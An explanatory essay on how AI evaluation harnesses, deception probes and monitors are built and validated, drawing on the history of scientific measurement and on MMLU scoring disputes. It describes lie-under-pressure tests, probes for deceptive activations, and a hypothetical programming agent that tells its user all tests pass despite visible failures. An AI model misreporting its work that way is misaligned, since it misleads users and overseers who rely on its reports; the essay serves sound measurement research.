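# How evaluation tools and interpretability monitors for AI are built, validated and maintained

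## What the instruments are and what they are meant to do

AI companies, governments and independent researchers use instruments to measure what AI systems can do and how they tend to behave. An instrument is anything that turns an AI system's behaviour or internal state into a reading, such as a test score, a label or an alarm. Most measurement uses three kinds of instrument. An evaluation harness is software that gives a system tasks, collects and scores its answers, and reports the result. An interpretability tool turns the numbers a system computes internally into a statement about what is going on inside it. A monitor runs alongside a system while it is in use and flags cases for a person or another program to act on.

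Anyone can check a kitchen scale with a known weight. No such weight exists for honesty or for skill at programming, so the people who build these instruments spend a lot of effort on finding out whether the readings mean what they seem to mean. (What would justify trust in a brand-new instrument is a matter of real dispute.)

A single question about one language model can show how the three kinds of instrument differ: does the model give false answers that it knows to be false? Readers need a few facts about language models to follow the answers.

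### What a language model does

A language model works on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens and gives each one a number. A token can be a single character, a few characters or a whole word. From the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, so the answer grows one token at a time.

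Researchers call the picking step sampling. It usually includes some deliberate randomness, so a model can answer the same question truthfully once and falsely the next time. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, notes that some variation remains even at a temperature of zero, for instance because the company that runs the model processes requests in batches. The format of the input also affects the answers. Developers train conversational models on text in a fixed format, with markers that show whose turn it is, and Open Evals, a team that publishes a guidebook on testing models, warns that some models perform terribly when the tester gets the format wrong.

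A model turns input tokens into output probabilities through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Ordinary users see only the inputs and outputs, but someone who has the model's files can also record the activations. Researchers call this white-box access.

On its own, a language model only produces text. To make it act, developers add a scaffold, which consists of prompts, tools, memory and a loop that carries out the model's requests, such as running a program or opening a web page, and returns the results. The model and scaffold together make an agent. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls the scaffold an "agent harness", a term easily confused with the evaluation harness. The guide also points out that testing an agent means testing the model and scaffold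 together, so a change to either can change the score. Testers usually run agents in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting anything else.

### Three instruments for one question

A model that repeats a wrong date it learned in training is mistaken, not lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by measuring accuracy as the match between a model's beliefs and the facts, and honesty as the match between its statements and its beliefs.

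Whether a language model believes anything in the human sense is an open argument, and researchers get round it with working definitions. For Ren and colleagues, a model's belief is the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a lie. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept any of three grounds for saying that a model believes a statement:

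- The text in front of the model contains clear evidence for the statement, such as the output of a tool that the model has just used.
- The model denies the statement under some pressure or incentive, but affirms it once researchers remove the pressure and change as little else as possible.
- The model does well on training data that it could only have mastered by taking the statement to be true.

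They define a "knowing falsehood" as an assertion that the model believes to be false. They accept the odd consequence that a knowing falsehood can be true if the model's belief is wrong. The definition deliberately excludes misleading but true statements and intentions to deceive that never lead to a false statement.

The MASK harness tests whether a language model lies under pressure. Each test example starts from a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The harness gives the model a human-written prompt in which honesty conflicts with another aim. For example, the model might have to draft a press statement for someone whom the true figure would embarrass. Separately, the harness asks about the proposition three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no propositions it adds two indirect questions to check that the answers are consistent.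 A second language model grades each reply, for the poverty question as above 5%, not above 5%, or no clear answer. Ordinary code then compares the reply under pressure with the neutral replies and records a lie if they contradict each other. The final score is the share of examples on which the model lied. The harness uses only text, so it works on any model that a tester can prompt.

An interpretability tool for the same question needs the model's activations. A common choice is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to recognise some property from the activations. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes a typical procedure. The researchers take pairs of texts that continue the same fact, one truthfully and one deceptively, run both through the model and record the activations at every layer. For each layer they fit a logistic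 regression, a standard method that finds the weighted sum of the activations that best separates the two groups, and they keep the layer that works best on another set of examples. The finished probe returns a score for every token of a new answer. A high score means that the activations at that token resemble those from the deceptive texts, which does not by itself show that the model is lying.

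A monitor checks a model that is doing real work. For example, a programming agent might tell its user that all the tests pass, although the output a few lines up shows two failures. By the first of the three grounds above, this is a knowing falsehood. Hollinsworth and colleagues define a monitor as a trusted system that flags specific behaviours in another, usually more powerful, model. It could be a second language model that reads the record of the agent's steps and gives each step a suspicion score from 0 to 100. It could also be a probe on the agent's activations, and the same probe could serve elsewhere as a research tool. It is a monitor when somebody has picked a threshold and any single case that scores above it triggers a response, such as a blocked action or a message to a human reviewer.

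So the three instruments address different versions of the question. MASK gives a rate over situations written in advance, the probe scores particular words, and the monitor assesses something that has just happened. A model can therefore do well on MASK and still trigger the monitor.

### The vocabulary of measurement

Honesty is a construct, meaning a property that nobody can observe directly and that a reading is meant to represent. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a construct with a criterion, which people can count directly. For example, accuracy on the exercises in a particular linear algebra textbook is a criterion, while mathematical reasoning is a construct.

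Validity is how well the evidence supports a particular use of a reading, so whether a test is valid depends on what it is used for. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its score is decent evidence that it can also do textbook linear algebra, but much weaker evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert. Likewise, a lie rate measured on prompts about press statements may be strong evidence about lying in press statements but weak evidence about whether a programming agent will admit that tests failed.

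Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree. If a harness measures a model's rate of lying as 30% on Monday and 45% on Tuesday, with the same settings, the harness has poor reliability. Because sampling is random, testers usually run each task several times and call each attempt a trial. A measurement can be reliable without being valid, as with a scale that always reads two kilos too high.

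Calibration means checking an instrument against cases whose answers are known independently, to find out how it errs. (In machine learning, the word often refers instead to whether a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right.) IAS (2022), a body that accredits laboratories, uses the two-step definition from the international vocabulary of metrology. First, the laboratory relates the values of known standards to the instrument's readings, including the uncertainties in both. Then it uses this relation to turn later readings into results. Ren and colleagues did the first step for their grader when they labelled 150 examples by hand and compared their labels with the grader's. In the second step, a grader's count can be corrected for its known errors. If it misses one lie in ten and never raises a false alarm, then 27 recorded lies mean about 30 real ones.

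Controls are a simpler check. A positive control is a case where the instrument must respond, and a negative control is a case where it must not. For a lie detector, the positive control could be a model that has just read a test failure and then denies it, and the negative control could be the same model reporting the failure correctly. Anthropic similarly recommends that every task in a harness have a reference solution, a working answer that every grader must accept. If a grader rejects it, either the task or the grader is faulty.

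The two key measures of an instrument that raises alarms are its true positive rate, the share of real cases it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags by mistake. If a monitor sees 100 lies and 10,000 honest statements, and flags 80 of the lies and 100 of the honest statements, its true positive rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 1%. More than half of its 180 alarms are still false, because honest statements are so much more common than lies. Raising the threshold for an alarm reduces false alarms but lets more lies through. Researchers therefore often fix the false positive rate first and then measure the share of real cases the instrument flags. *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of deception by tool-using agents, does this at false positive rates of 1% and 2%.

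### How a reading goes wrong

An instrument can measure something other than what it was built to measure. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a probe trained to pick out the true answer, using only conversations in which the model is supposed to answer truthfully. In these examples the true answer is always the answer the task calls for, so the training data don't determine which of the two the probe learns to track. When the probe is then applied to yes-or-no questions where the instructions call for a lie, the two answers are opposites. A probe that tracks the called-for answer will do worse than chance at detecting the truth. The truth may still be in the activations, so this result doesn't show that the model has hidden or lost it. Adding more training examples of the same sort wouldn't help, because only examples where the two answers differ can show which one the probe tracks.

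In other cases the instrument measures the right thing inaccurately, for example because it has too few examples or a poor grader. If a model lies in 30% of the situations a test is meant to cover, a test with only twenty of those situations will give a rate of 20% or less, or 40% or more, in nearly half of all runs. Ren and colleagues instruct their grader to treat phrases such as "some people say" as no clear answer. A looser grader would count some of these hedges as lies, which would make the estimate of lying less accurate. In these cases, more examples, more trials and a better grader each reduce a different part of the error.

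Third, the instrument may be broken and still return a plausible number. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research results. The grader had been rejecting "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", some task descriptions were ambiguous, and some results were impossible to reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after these faults were fixed and the model was given a less restrictive scaffold, though the change of scaffold accounts for an unknown part of the increase. The International Network's guide also lists faults in how the model is run, such as a wrong conversation format or a software bug, and notes that they are hard to spot in overall results.

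A fault of that kind could even make a model look perfectly honest on the lie test. MASK's honesty score is one minus the share of lies, and it does not count evasive replies, or cases where the model shows no consistent belief, as lies. A model that returned gibberish to every prompt because someone had botched the format would therefore get a perfect score. Ren and colleagues report evasions and missing beliefs separately, so the problem would be obvious in the full breakdown but not in the headline figure. A positive control would also expose the fault, because a model that is certain to lie would get a perfect score when run through the same set-up.

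## How a new instrument can come to be trusted

A positive control, such as a model that is certain to lie, only helps if researchers know the right answer independently of the instrument they are testing. For a new instrument, there may be no such case. Physicists faced the same problem decades ago, and much of the useful thinking about it comes from the history and philosophy of science.

The sociologist Harry Collins called this difficulty the experimenters' regress. Suppose physicists build a detector for something nobody has observed. They can't tell whether the detector works without knowing what it should read, which depends on whether the thing is there, and they need a working detector to find that out.

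Most experiments escape this circle because success is obvious. Collins described a researcher who struggled to build a type of laser, despite experience and good contacts in the field. But a working laser of this type can vaporise concrete, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* quotes Collins admitting that nobody ever doubted when one was working. Some AI tests resemble the laser, since a program written by a model either runs or doesn't. Tests of honesty are much more like the detector, because it isn't obvious when they have worked.

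### Weber's gravitational waves

Collins's main case is the work of Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland. General relativity predicts that objects such as black holes send out gravitational waves, which should make solid objects on Earth vibrate very slightly. Weber suspended a large aluminium bar in a vacuum, shielded it from ordinary shaking, and used crystals to turn its vibrations into an electrical signal. Noise could also produce a signal, so he ran two bars far apart and counted the moments when both signals rose above a threshold. To estimate how many of these coincidences chance alone would produce, he shifted one bar's record in time and counted again. A higher count without the shift would suggest that something had disturbed both bars at once.

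According to Feiten's seminar handout on Collins's work, *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Weber claimed in 1969 to have detected about seven peaks a day. In *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (2010), Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher who became Collins's main opponent, puts that rate at about a thousand times what relativity predicted. Others still found the claim credible enough to follow up, but six other experiments found no gravitational waves.

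In *The Seven Sexes*, Collins (1975) explained why this didn't settle the matter. A scientist whose result fails to replicate can always reply that the second experiment was badly done. Experimenting is a skill, and the only direct sign that someone has done it well is the right result, but the two sides disagree about what the right result is. Weber criticised all six experiments, and his own critics found fault with five of them.

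Collins interviewed the physicists and found that they often judged each other's work on other grounds, including the size of the laboratory, the prestige of the university, and even nationality. A null result could mean that there were no waves or that the experimenter lacked skill. In Collins's account, the dispute ended around 1975 because some physicists stopped leaving both possibilities open and rejected Weber's findings. *Son of Seven Sexes* (Collins, 1981) credits the physicist Garwin with the first published statements of this kind, after which others followed. So physicists came to agree on whose experiments were competent at the same time as they came to agree that Weber had seen nothing.

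Franklin replies that the physicists had good reasons. Weber's critics calibrated their detectors by injecting pulses of known energy. Their own analysis found the pulses, but Weber's method did not, whether he or his critics used it. Such pulses are surrogate signals, which experimenters can produce on demand to stand in for real ones. The critics also exchanged data and analysis programs, and ran Weber's preferred analysis on their own data and still found nothing.

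Ronald Drever and his colleagues also tested Weber's suggestion that a bar might hold stored energy that a wave could release, which would make his detector more sensitive than anyone thought. They spent two months injecting pulses too weak to detect, and none became detectable. They also injected trains of five equal pulses. If the bar had been releasing stored energy, the early pulses should have used it up and come out larger than the later ones, but the pulse height did not change significantly.

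In response to the injected pulses, Collins (1985) points out in *Changing Order* that calibration only works if the substitute signal affects the detector in the same way as a real wave. The critics applied an electrostatic pulse to one end of the bar, while a gravitational wave would act on the whole bar. One researcher raised this objection and tried to calibrate his detector with the changing gravity of a small rotating bar instead. Collins thinks Weber could have rejected this too, because the pull of a nearby moving mass isn't a gravitational wave. In his view, Weber weakened his own case by accepting the electrostatic test.

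### What each side established

Collins is right that any calibration assumes the surrogate resembles the real signal in the ways that matter. Repeating the calibration with the same surrogate can't test that assumption. He is also right that a determined defender can always find another reason not to concede.

The physicists may still have had scientific grounds for rejecting Weber, since, as Feiten notes, people may use non-scientific criteria even when scientific ones are available. Some of what Collins counts as non-scientific is also decent evidence. A laboratory's history of failures bears on whether its next result is sound, though its nationality doesn't.

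Some of the evidence against Weber did not depend on a surrogate. He once reported coincidences between two detectors whose data were later found to have been recorded four hours apart. No gravitational wave, whatever its form, could have caused those coincidences, so his procedure had produced a signal where there could be none. This was a failed negative control, and no argument about electrostatic pulses can change that. Weber also admitted to a programming error that had created false coincidences.

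Franklin's evidence gave physicists good reason to distrust Weber's readings. It gives weaker support for the claim that the critics' detectors would have caught a real wave, because that claim still depends on how closely the pulse resembles a wave. Franklin replies that the case is unusual, since in most experiments the surrogate is clearly adequate, and when that is in doubt, physicists work hard to establish it. Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, examines a particle accelerator where calibration and measurement are closely intertwined, and finds no regress there either.

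The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Collins denies ever having said that Weber's critics were irrational. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (Collins, 2018), he claims only that data can't settle a dispute in the short term while scientists are still prepared to argue. He also describes how later teams rehearsed for a real detection with blind injections, which are fake signals secretly inserted into the detectors. Even then, he says, the analysis relied on assumptions that nobody could prove, so the scientists had to agree on what the data meant. When a detector recorded a wave in September 2015, Collins was convinced within days. He expects physicists to be able to judge later experiments by their results, as people judge the laser, so the circle is worst for the first instrument of its kind.

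### Thermometers without a standard

Early thermometer makers had much less to go on than Weber's critics, who had a theory of the signal they were looking for. As the philosopher Hasok Chang recounts in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), thermometer makers usually marked the levels of the liquid in freezing and boiling water and divided the distance between them into a hundred equal parts. This assumes that the liquid expands evenly as it warms. But when a mercury thermometer made this way reads 50 degrees, an alcohol one reads 44 and a water one 26. To find out which liquid expands evenly, one has to plot its volume against the true temperature, which requires a thermometer already known to be right.

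In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to judge thermometers without knowing the true temperature. He built thermometers of the same type that differed in their details and checked whether they agreed, a test Chang calls comparability. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed much better, so Regnault preferred air. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that comparability is a minimal condition for calling something a measurable quantity, since one situation can't have several temperatures just because the instruments differ.

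This test is useful because an instrument can fail it even when nobody knows the right answer. Passing proves less than failing, because air might expand unevenly in the same way in every thermometer, and Regnault never ruled that out. His comparisons also stopped at about 340°C. He could always have varied some other detail, so he eventually had to judge that the agreement was good enough to work with.

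Chang calls the wider process epistemic iteration. People start from a standard that they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the original. Early instruments for showing heat earned trust because they roughly matched the sense of touch. Once people trusted them, they could show that touch was wrong, for example when the same lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one. Something similar can happen with an automatic grader. People label examples and use them to check the grader, and then some of the disagreements turn out to be mistakes in the labels. (This only works if somebody re-examines the disagreements on their merits. Changing the labels to match the grader would produce perfect agreement and no knowledge.)

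### Agreement between different instruments

Regnault compared instruments of the same type, which may all share a fault, so comparing different types gives stronger evidence. Chang describes the potter Josiah Wedgwood, who measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. Each was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, but they agreed with each other, which was their main strength.

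The philosopher Ian Hacking made the general argument with microscopes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) recounts. Biologists see the same pattern of small dense bodies in cells with ordinary, fluorescence, electron and other microscopes. These microscopes rely on different physical processes and go wrong in different ways, so it would be a preposterous coincidence if they all produced the same false pattern. Hacking adds that observers can intervene by staining a cell or injecting fluid into it, then check that the image changes as they expect.

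Hacking's argument relies on theories of light and of microscopes, because people need them to say that two microscopes are different. *Perspectival Instruments* (Creţu, 2022) takes seriously the worry that the theory of an instrument and the theory of what it measures might only support each other. But Hacking's argument doesn't require either theory to be perfect. Biologists went on trusting microscope images after the physicist Ernst Abbe changed the theory of how microscopes work. The argument does require the instruments to have separate sources of error. Two language models trained on much of the same text may make the same mistakes when they grade answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

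### Knowledge about an instrument, and knowledge inside it

Testing an instrument on known cases and comparing it with other instruments both examine its readings, not how it produces them. Eran Tal, a philosopher of measurement, puts more weight on understanding how the instrument works. In his account, calibrating an instrument means modelling how its reading depends on the quantity of interest, the surroundings and the instrument itself. *The Epistemology of Measurement* adds that claims about accuracy and error only make sense relative to the idealised assumptions of such a model.

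A model of how an instrument works lets people trust its readings in conditions they haven't tested, but it relies on assumptions that may be false. For example, hanging known weights from a spring scale on a warm afternoon shows how to correct its readings at that temperature. Someone who also knows how the spring's stiffness changes with temperature can correct its readings in a cold warehouse, where nobody has tested it.

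Such models are hard to build for many AI instruments because the instruments are themselves machine-learned. A probe has no part with a property that an engineer can look up, such as the stiffness of a spring. Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, argues that a learned instrument's behaviour depends on its training data and on hidden assumptions as well as on its design, and that this creates risks beyond random noise. The probe that tracked the called-for answer instead of the true one had this kind of fault.

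In *Thing Knowledge* (2004), Davis Baird describes knowledge that people build into devices and never fully write down. After Michael Faraday made a wire rotate around a magnet in 1821, he sent small working copies of the device to colleagues. They could produce the effect without having Faraday's skill or agreeing with his explanation.

Releasing an evaluation harness partly answers Collins's point about skill. Software is far easier to copy than a laboratory, and the harness includes dozens of small decisions about prompts, time limits and odd answers that a published description would leave out. But anyone who copies the harness also copies its faults. If ten laboratories run it and get the same score, they have shown that the software is portable, not that ten independent measurements of the model agree.

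### Validity in psychology and machine learning

Psychologists have long faced this problem, since they can't inject a known quantity of intelligence or anxiety into a person. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the classic approach for cases where no single outcome can serve as the right answer. Researchers state a theory that connects the construct with other constructs and with observable things, then check its predictions. If a test measures a model's honesty, for example, the score should fall when lying is rewarded, recover when the reward is removed, and barely change when researchers reword a neutral question. When a prediction fails, either the test or the theory may be wrong. The reasoning is still circular, but it now depends on many separate predictions, which are less likely to all come out right by accident.

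In 1989, Samuel Messick combined the various kinds of evidence into a single judgement about the conclusions people draw from scores and the actions they base on them. He distinguished two threats to that judgement. A test can leave out part of the construct it is meant to measure, as a lie test made up entirely of press statements would. It can also measure something irrelevant, such as how well the model copes with an unusual prompt format.

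In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) apply this tradition to machine-learning benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that researchers use to score and rank models. They write the basic structure as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurements M of a set of models F support an inference I only when combined with assumptions A. Validation means stating those assumptions and finding evidence for them.

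The simplest inference is from the tasks in the benchmark to other tasks of the same kind. A benchmark gives a model's average error on its *n* examples:

$$\hat{R}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here *f(x)* is the model's answer to an example, *y* is the correct answer, and *ℓ* measures how far apart they are. What researchers want is the expected error, the average over the whole population that the examples came from. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are together sufficient for the step from one to the other:

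- The evaluation data are independent of the model, so nobody has trained the model on them, for instance.
- The examples are independent random draws from one fixed distribution.
- There are enough examples for the average to come close to the expected error.

Weaker versions of these conditions are sometimes enough, but they may require more data. With 400 independent questions and a true success rate of 80%, for example, the standard error is two percentage points, so a one-point gap between two models could easily be due to chance. Many tests of language models have trouble meeting the second condition. The prompts for MASK, for instance, are not a random sample of all the situations in which a model might lie.

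Bigger claims need more assumptions. ImageNet is a benchmark on which models sort images into fixed categories. To conclude from rising scores that the field is getting better at image classification, researchers have to assume that the gains carry over to other sets of images and that tasks of this kind represent what they mean by image classification. The Fragile Families Challenge asked researchers to predict how young people's lives would turn out, and every model did poorly. To conclude that life outcomes are unpredictable, researchers must first rule out more ordinary explanations, such as too little data or a missing variable.

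Freiesleben and Zezulka take a four-step procedure from psychological testing. Researchers define the inference they want to draw, specify the conditions it needs, collect evidence for and against those conditions, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. The last step makes the procedure practical, because a team that can't show that its lie test covers programming agents can still use the test as long as it makes no claims about programming agents. Researchers still have to judge how much evidence is enough, as Regnault did.

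### Two proposals for a metrology of AI

Researchers have called for a metrology, or science of measurement, for AI at least twice, and meant quite different things by it. In *Metrology for AI*, Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) want researchers to treat existing benchmarks as instruments and publish their characteristics. One such characteristic is resolution, the smallest difference an instrument can detect. A metre rule's resolution is too coarse to measure the thickness of a sheet of paper. AI researchers regularly declare one system better than another without asking whether the benchmark's resolution is fine enough to detect the difference between them.

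Welty and colleagues use the example of WS353, a set of 353 word pairs for testing how well software judges similarity of meaning. Thirteen people rated every pair from 0 to 10, and another sixteen rated only 200 of them. Researchers usually score a system by how closely its ranking of the pairs matches the ranking of the average human ratings. Those averages are also measurements and have errors. The order in which raters see the pairs might also matter. Someone who has just compared "professor" with "botanist" may rate "professor" and "cucumber" differently from someone who has just seen "money" and "laundering". Welty and colleagues say that changing the instructions or what raters see first creates a new instrument. They also adopt metrology's principle that nobody can know the true value of what is being measured, so a reference set of human ratings is a standard that people have agreed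 to use, with no guarantee that it is right.

In *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) are much less interested in rescuing existing benchmarks. They compare AI to science in the seventeenth century, when scientists built the microscopes and telescopes they used. Instrument-making later became a separate profession, and they want the same for language model evaluation, partly because the people who build models and benchmarks have other incentives, such as earning citations or showing off a new product.

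They would also give up on measuring general abilities such as reasoning. A scholar and someone copying from an answer key can both get 100% in an exam, so the score alone can't show which ability produced it. They would prefer tests for a particular job, with limits set by people who know that job, fresh examples generated for each test, and software that customers can run on their own models. They cite Air Canada, which had to honour a discount its chatbot had invented. An airline could have a second language model play difficult customers, then use fixed rules to check whether the chatbot ever promised anything that broke company policy.

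The two proposals are in tension. Fresh examples prevent models from memorising a test, but by Welty and colleagues' standard a changed test may be a new instrument, so someone has to show that this month's version is as hard as last month's before comparing scores. Welty and colleagues could also describe the precision of WS353 perfectly and still not know whether it measures anything a customer cares about. Saxon and colleagues have the better answer for a company with a well-defined job to fill. Their approach is less useful to a government that wants to know whether a model could do something dangerous that nobody has deployed it to do, because there is no job description to test against.

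### Four tests of trust

Suppose researchers have trained a probe to detect lies in a new model. The accounts above suggest four tests for it, but no combination of them guarantees a correct result, as Franklin says of his own list of experimental strategies.

The researchers can begin with known cases. Physicists check a new spectrometer, which separates light into its wavelengths, on the well-known spectral lines of hydrogen. For the probe, the known cases might include a test model in which researchers have planted a tendency to lie, which serves the same purpose as the injected pulses. Collins's objection applies here too, since planted lies may produce different activations from lies a model learned in ordinary training. Researchers also need to know the answers rather than merely expect them. Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas stopped looking for errors in a measurement of the electron's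 magnetic properties once it gave the value their theory predicted, but later experiments converged on a different value.

The researchers can check the probe's self-agreement without knowing the right answers. They train several versions of the probe on different samples of the same kind of data, then check whether the versions give similar scores to the same statements. If the versions disagree badly, the researchers shouldn't trust any single one of them, but even versions that agree may share a mistake that came from the data.

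To check the probe independently, the researchers need an instrument with different weaknesses, such as a test that asks the model the same question again without any pressure to lie. Before they treat agreement between the two as evidence, they should check where the probe's training labels came from. If the labels came from that same test, the two will agree partly because the probe was trained to match it.

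The hardest test is to model the instrument's errors well enough to predict them. The researchers might predict how many more false alarms the probe will raise on fiction than on factual reports, and then check. They also have to count their own attempts. In the 1960s, particle physicists looked for new particles as bumps in graphs and usually accepted a bump three standard deviations above the background. At any one position on a graph, chance produces a bump that large only 0.27% of the time, but physicists were plotting so many graphs that false bumps were likely to turn up every year, so they began to require four standard deviations. Researchers who try a thousand combinations of layer and training set, and report the one that best detects lies, may likewise be reporting a chance result.

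## How an evaluation harness turns a model's answers into a score

An evaluation harness has many parts, and researchers need to know them to predict its errors. Each part involves choices, some of which can shift a model's score by more than the gap between two competing models.

### One question from file to score

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, an article from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, uses an MMLU question as an example. The question is how glucose gets into a muscle cell, and the right answer out of four is a protein transporter called GLUT4.

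The question starts as a row in a data file. A short program, the task file, specifies which columns hold the question, the choices and the answer. Many datasets store the correct answer as a number, which the task file converts to a letter. If the task file shuffles the choices, it must also change the letter to match. It also has to handle irregular rows. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, mention a school science test called ARC in which a single question has five choices and almost all the others have four.

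A prompt template then turns the row into the text the model receives. For MMLU, this is typically a line naming the subject, then the question, the choices labelled A to D, and the word "Answer:". Testers usually put five solved questions before the one being asked, so the model has examples of the reply they expect.

Next, the harness asks the model for either the probability of a particular continuation, such as the letter A, or a written answer. Written answers need sampling settings, including the temperature, a maximum length and a rule for when to stop. The stopping rule is easy to get wrong. Open Evals describes models trained on code that often produce a line break and a tab as one token. If the task stops only at the token for a plain line break, these models keep generating text.

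The harness also has to find the answer in the model's reply. A model may write three paragraphs about insulin before choosing a multiple-choice letter, so harnesses often search for a fixed pattern. The documentation for *Inspect*, a widely used framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes a maths test in which the model is told to end with a line starting "ANSWER:". A reply without that line is marked incorrect even if it contains the right number. The score therefore measures both mathematical ability and compliance with the format.

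The grader compares the extracted answer with the answer key, so a wrong key or an unreliable grader makes the score unreliable even if the rest of the harness works well. The comparison is trivial when the answer is a letter. For free text, the grader may look for the expected phrase anywhere in the reply, or a language model may judge whether the reply matches the key. One of Inspect's ready-made graders has the model under test grade its own answers unless the tester picks another model.

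Finally, the harness averages the results. Suppose a model gets 90% of 100 biology questions right and 50% of 400 law questions. Its score is 58% if the harness averages over questions, but 70% if it averages over subjects. MMLU's official script averages over questions. Biderman and colleagues report that the choice shifts MMLU results by several percentage points, and that researchers often publish results without mentioning which average they used.

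### Two designs

Biderman and colleagues maintain lm-eval, a harness from the non-profit research lab EleutherAI. It separates tasks, which build requests and process the replies, from model objects, which answer the requests in whatever way suits each model. The three main kinds of request are for the probability of a given text after a prompt, the average probability of the tokens in a whole document, and newly generated text. Anyone who connects a new model to these requests can run it on the existing tasks that use them.

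lm-eval is neutral about which tests matter, but it comes with default settings for each one. Where practice differs, its maintainers first follow whatever the developers of large models agree on, then any clear official implementation, and only then the habits of people who evaluate models. Their reasons are mostly practical. Developers are hard to persuade, and outsiders often can't rerun a closed model, so they have to copy its developer's method to get comparable numbers. This makes scores easier to compare, but it doesn't make the developers' method the best measure of anything.

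Inspect divides a test differently, into a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The solver produces the final answer to each question, and may be a single call to the model, a conversation with hints, or an agent that works for hours. A tester can replace the solver without changing the dataset or the scorer, which makes Inspect convenient for testing agents.

### Scoring by likelihood

When a harness requests probabilities, the model doesn't have to write anything. The harness attaches a possible answer *y* to the prompt *x*, runs the model once, and reads off the probability of each of the answer's *m* tokens given everything before it. Probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add:

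$$\log P(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_0,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

The harness does this for every option and takes the one with the highest total as the model's answer. It does not sample from the model, so temperature has no effect.

Suppose option A is one token with a log-probability of −1.2, and option B is four tokens with log-probabilities totalling −4.0. A harness that compares the sums picks A, which has a probability of about 30% against less than 2% for B. Summing favours short answers because extra tokens can only lower the total. If the harness divides each sum by the number of tokens, A scores −1.2 and B scores −1.0, so it records B as the model's answer. Dividing can favour long stock phrases too much, because their first word makes the rest almost certain and so raises the average.

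Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, so lm-eval can divide by length in bytes instead. Another rule subtracts the log-probability that the answer has without the question, to measure how much the question raised it. If A is 8 bytes long and B is 20, and their log-probabilities without the question are −1.0 and −9.0, the four rules disagree:

| Rule | Option A | Option B | Recorded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
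| Sum | −1.2 | −4.0 | A |
| Mean per token | −1.2 | −1.0 | B |
| Mean per byte | −0.15 | −0.20 | A |
| Gain from the question | −0.2 | +5.0 | B |

Harnesses can avoid the length problem by listing the options in the prompt and comparing only the letters, each of which is normally a single token. But the model then has to be able to answer by letter. Biderman and colleagues ran the harder part of ARC both ways. Mistral-7B scored 50.1% when the harness compared full answers that weren't listed in the prompt, and 72.4% with letters. GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model, fell from 38.0% with full answers to 26.6% with letters, roughly what guessing would give. On the easier part of ARC, it fell from 72.4% to 26.5%. The model clearly had much of the knowledge, and the researchers' reading of its output suggests that it didn't follow the lettered format.

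Many companies that offer models over the internet don't reveal their models' probabilities, so outsiders can't use likelihood scoring and have to score written answers instead.

### One test, three scores

In 2023, these details caused a public discrepancy in MMLU scores. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower on Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models, which used lm-eval, than Meta's own paper had reported. Hugging Face then ran three implementations of MMLU on the same models: the original code from the test's creators, Stanford University's HELM, and the January 2023 version of lm-eval.

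| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The prompts differed only slightly, for example whether the word "Choices:" came before the options. The implementations differed more in what they counted as an answer. The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters and ignored all other tokens. HELM had the model produce an answer, so a model whose most probable next word was "Zygote" got no credit, even if it ranked the right letter above the other three. The lm-eval version compared the probabilities of the complete answers, letter and text together. LLaMA led Falcon by almost eight points with the original code and trailed it by about four with lm-eval.

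Contributors to lm-eval changed its version to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning the leaderboard, which made the scores comparable with published ones. The old version did not necessarily measure knowledge badly, since GPT-NeoX did better on it than on HELM's version or the original. HELM and the original code agreed closely, but this is weak evidence that they were right, because both depend on the model's handling of answer letters.

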